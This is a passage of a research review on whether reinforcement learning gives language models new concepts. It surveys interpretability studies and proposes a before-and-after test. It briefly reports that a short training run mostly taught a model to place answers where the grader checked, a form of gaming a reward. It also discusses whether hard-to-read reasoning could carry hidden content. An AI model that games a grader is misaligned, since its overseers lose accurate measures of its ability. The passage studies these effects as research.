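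OpenAI could investigate this by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at the primitive set conjecture, with the same tools, and counting how often each finds the method. The base model would have to predate the published proof.

The Navier–Stokes proof is even harder to attribute, because any of several factors could have been decisive. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and gave the agents the solution to an easier problem. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming system, to pass useful findings between groups, and switched midway to a version of the model with more training.

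Epoch AI's benchmark removes some of these complications, because every model works without human guidance and has the same tools and budget. Astra produced two solutions and the other models produced none, which suggests a difference between the models themselves. But Astra may have had better training text, a larger network or more reinforcement learning than its predecessors, and the scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

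Search alone may also explain more of these results than it seems to. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. The system carried forward partial results and failed attempts over 15 rounds, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that another company's model could reach the idea with enough organised search. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and if they told the system so, they gave it the first of Gowers's hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro also isn't a base model, so the experiment can't show what a base model would have found.

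All these proofs consist of words and mathematical symbols, so people can express the ideas in them, even those that nobody had written down before. The results are therefore poor evidence for concepts beyond human language. The unit distance model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look," but the remark doesn't explain why the model chose that direction over the many others it could have tried. Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of additional thought lies behind each written step.

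## What reinforcement learning changes inside a language model

A model could have a new concept that never appears in its answers if the thought behind a proof goes beyond the written steps. Most researchers who have compared models' internal activity before and after reinforcement learning report that training mainly strengthens or redirects what the starting model already had. But the models they studied had at most 32 billion parameters, none was known to be superhuman, and familiar concepts are easier to detect with these methods than new ones.

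### Small changes in word choice

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token choices of base and trained models in four pairs with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The base model solved the problems in MATH-500, and the researchers recorded the trained model's first choice at every token. The two models had the same first choice at 96% to 99% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was on average about the second most likely token for the base model. The base model also tended to be unusually uncertain at those positions.

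Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already contains and doesn't teach new capabilities. The small number of tokens it changes doesn't establish this. If it changes 2% of a 1,000-token solution, it changes 20 tokens. If the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of 20%, it will make all 20 choices about once in 10^14 attempts. Changing a few token preferences can therefore make a model routinely produce a solution that it would almost never have produced before.

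Familiar tokens can also express an unfamiliar idea. The paper says that the trained models never preferred a token outside the base model's top five, but its results table shows that they did so for 0.01% to 0.12% of tokens. The higher rate is about one token in a 1,000-token solution, and one token can introduce the decisive step. The comparison also follows the base model's solutions, so it misses any line of reasoning that only the trained model would start.

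In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. Accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. This result was guaranteed because both models always output their most probable token, which made the corrected text identical to the trained model's own.

A cheap training method provides better evidence. It takes 50 problems that the base model solves only some of the time, then adjusts the model at its most uncertain tokens to favour choices from correct answers over choices from wrong ones. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2% for $5. One version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and cost about $600, and another scored 48.5% and cost about $6,300. The cheap method still rewards the model's own correct answers, although Akgül and colleagues call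 it free of reinforcement learning. The result suggests that a little training of this kind can produce most of the improvement from a long run, at least on these tests.

### Features before and after training

Researchers often look inside a model with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of the model's activations as a mixture of a few of them. One feature might be active on dates and another on French text. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

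In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points in GRPO training, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that strengthened marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those that weakened more often represented the problem's content, such as objects and units.

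Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations raised its rate of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The rate of correct answers in any format changed much less. The short training run had mostly taught the model to put its answer where the grader checked for it. After 2,000 more training steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

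Du and colleagues also found a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy substantially, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation that the model sustains over many steps, which a fixed addition to its activations can't reproduce.

A crosscoder gives two or more models a shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature belongs to that model. If the length is 3 in the trained model and 1 in the base model, the trained model's share is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means only the trained model does.

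*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with imitation on the same base models and training data. Imitation produced many features with shares above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few.

Shi and colleagues then took general-knowledge questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. A small set of features, 50 in one pair of models and 16 in another, was more active in the trained model on all five tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the base model let it answer 13% to 56% correctly. They infer from this that the base model already had the necessary knowledge.

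The amplification result is weaker than it looks because it comes from multiple-choice questions that the base model had always got wrong. Any disturbance that changed the model's answers could only raise its score, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

Some features seem to belong only to the trained model. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Amplifying a single feature raised the rate at which the model named a valid tool by 65 percentage points, in a test with 40 prompts. But the most distinctive features detected the template for a tool call, a format that people designed. The crosscoder also reserved a tenth of its dictionary for features exclusive to the trained model, so it was bound to contain some. In an ordinary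 crosscoder, the features that were associated more with the trained model formed no separate group.

### Attention heads that appear during training

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that become important during training. They estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the model's output by comparing the connection's activity on two prompts, one containing an answer typical of that model and the other an answer typical of the model it was being compared with. They kept the highest-scoring connections in each model, and counted a head as emergent if it was part of those connections in the trained model but not in the starting model.

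Imitation added many attention heads, most of which stayed active until the end of training. During GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, heads appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained at the end.

Switching off emergent heads had mixed effects. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, setting the outputs of about five to ten of these heads to zero lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6% and the AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, doing the same raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the scores changed by one, three and four problems, respectively.

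For GRPO, the researchers changed the strength of the emergent heads in the starting model. Halving the strength of the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of training on GSM8K lowered the starting model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised its MATH score from 56% to 63%. If the AIME effect is real, those heads already helped the model on AIME before training. "Emergent" would then mean only that a head's estimated contribution had risen above a cut-off, not that it had acquired a new function. Some of the apparent change could also come from the prompts, because the method traced the two models on different text.

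### Knowing when to use a skill

Training could teach a model when to use the skills it already has, without changing the skills themselves. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to reproduce the effect of training in the base model. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushed the model towards taking that kind of step.

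The base model then solved new problems, with help whenever the trained model would have written a different token. At those points, the researchers used the trained model's activations to choose which direction to add to the base model. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, this affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Trained model | Base | Base with help | Trained | Share of gain recovered |
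|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation, 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three test sets, the method recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For four distilled models it recovered about 8%, or 11% when a model with both kinds of training was included. Choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation gives it new ones.

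This is probably the best internal evidence for sharpening, but for the 7B and 32B models it leaves about 40% to 50% of the gain on the two harder test sets unexplained. A dozen types of step may be too crude to capture the rest, or training may have added something else. The method also uses the trained model throughout, so a new concept in that model could still influence the base model's output. Knowing when to use a skill can itself be a concept, like a rule in chess for when space is worth more than a pawn.

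The table also casts doubt on the largest comparison by Akgül and colleagues. They measured the same trained 32B model at only 64.6% on MATH-500, close to the 63.6% from their low-compute method. Venhoff and colleagues, who used a language model to grade the answers, measured 95.8%. The lower score may reflect problems with answer format or length. If so, the low-compute method matched a score that greatly underestimated the trained model's accuracy.

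*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a much broader change. It treats reasoning as a series of switches between internal states. It reports that fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters organise those switches differently from their base models, and that transplanting the fine-tuned models' dynamics into base models improved the base models' results on hard problems. The two accounts may be compatible, since fine-tuning can thoroughly reorganise a model's reasoning while the model still uses skills it already had.

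### What these methods can miss

A linear probe, like those used on AlphaZero, needs a label from a person, so it can't find a concept that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder works without labels, but people or language models name its features afterwards and may give a new concept the nearest familiar name. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct activations from a limited number of features. A concept that matters in one solution out of 1,000 does little to improve that reconstruction, so it may not get its own feature.

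A concept can also go undetected because of when activations are recorded. Du and colleagues built their dictionary from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, so an idea that forms halfway through a proof might be missing from it.

Counting changed parameters is even less informative. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RLVR changes fewer parameters than supervised training, measured in the number format models commonly use, which rounds away small changes. For example, a parameter of 1 that grows by 0.3% still counts as 1. Akgül and colleagues found that an add-on with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model could reproduce the trained model's accuracy. But 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 19 million parameters, and a chess concept in the AlphaZero study was a list of at most 16,384 weights in the layer the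 researchers studied most. A tiny fraction of a language model's parameters therefore has room for many new concepts.

The training may also have given the model little chance to form new concepts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for writing a specific film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model with an initial success rate of about 3.5% learned to produce it, but one that started at about 0.5% did not. They report that partial credit can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. In this task, though, partial credit measured how close the text was to the quotation, so the reward already contained the answer. A search for new concepts would need partial credit that measures progress without describing the solution, such as the numerical limit in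 the minimum overlap problem.

### Strange language in reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning look strange. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from a base model and reported that its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

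That drop could mean that mixing languages helped the model, since a phrase in one language may be shorter or more precise than its equivalent in another. But a second reward can also lower performance by competing with the reward for correct answers. Neither explanation requires a new concept, since people already wrote in both languages.

An experiment could separate odd wording from hidden content. Researchers could stop the model after a strange passage, replace the passage with a plain paraphrase, and let the model continue. If it succeeded as often as before, the strange wording carried nothing that the paraphrase lacked. They would also need to try meaningless text of the same length, because extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content. The original passage would be evidence of a new concept only if the model did better with it than with either replacement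 on many problems, and preferably if it also helped another model.

Ordinary words can be just as hard to interpret. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to study a reasoning model's internal state just before it writes "wait". Some features made the word more likely and others made it less likely, and many of the second group belonged only to the fine-tuned model. Strengthening or weakening particular features made the model restart its reasoning, continue for longer or finish. Readers therefore can't infer much from the word about which of these the model will do next. But these are all familiar ways of managing a line of thought, so the internal activity behind a plain word isn't necessarily a new concept either.

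### Giving machine concepts a name

If a model did have a concept with no human name, people could try to name it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend coining such words and show how a model can learn them. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained only the numbers for that word, until using it in a prompt produced the behaviour they wanted. One of their words controlled the length of the model's answers.

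This shows that a new word can control a model, but not that the word names something people lack, since people already understand answer length. To help test a candidate concept with the same method, researchers could train a word on solutions that seem to depend on the concept, then ask the model to define the word in plain language. If another model did equally well with only the definition, existing words could express the concept. If the new word worked but the definition failed, the concept might be hard to express, or the model might be bad at describing what it does.

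### A before-and-after test

A more decisive study would apply the filters that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero to a language model before and after reinforcement learning. The model would need to be superhuman at a stated task and to have learned only from reward after base training.

The researchers would start with problems that the trained model regularly solves but the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts. They would compare successful and failed continuations of the same partial solution, and look for a direction in the trained model's activations that separates the two groups. As in chess, some direction will nearly always separate them, so most candidates would be useless.

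To test whether a candidate direction is teachable, researchers could find other solutions in which it is active, train a copy of the base model on them, and test the copy on different problems. As with AlphaZero's students, the copy would have to improve more than one trained on an equal number of randomly chosen solutions.

Showing that a concept is new would be harder in language models than in chess. Researchers would naturally compare the trained model's solutions with human writing on the same subject from before the model's training cutoff. But the two also differ in layout and phrasing, so a direction might look new only because it marks a line break. Rewriting both sets in the same style would reduce this problem, but experts would still have to search the literature for the idea.

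Researchers should run the same tests on the base model. If the concept is also active in the base model's rare successes, reinforcement learning only made the model use it more often, whether or not the concept is new to people.

Suppressing the concept, as suggested for AlphaZero, would help show whether the model needs it to beat people. Suppressing random directions of the same size would show how much any such intervention hurts performance. Even if the model stopped beating people only when the real concept was suppressed, it might have learned another way to beat them if it had trained without that concept from the start. Repeating the training with the concept suppressed throughout would test this, but would take much more compute.

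No published study seems to have made this whole comparison. Shi and colleagues came close to part of it by moving features between models and measuring the effect, but they compared the trained model with its base model, not with human writing. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic test of whether training can create new features. They chose the target features themselves, so a positive result would show that a feature was new to the model but not that it was new to people.

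TTT-Discover may be the most practical open system to start with, because it has beaten the best human results on some tasks using a model that anyone can download. But that model isn't a base model, and researchers would first have to check that what it learns on one problem helps it on another.
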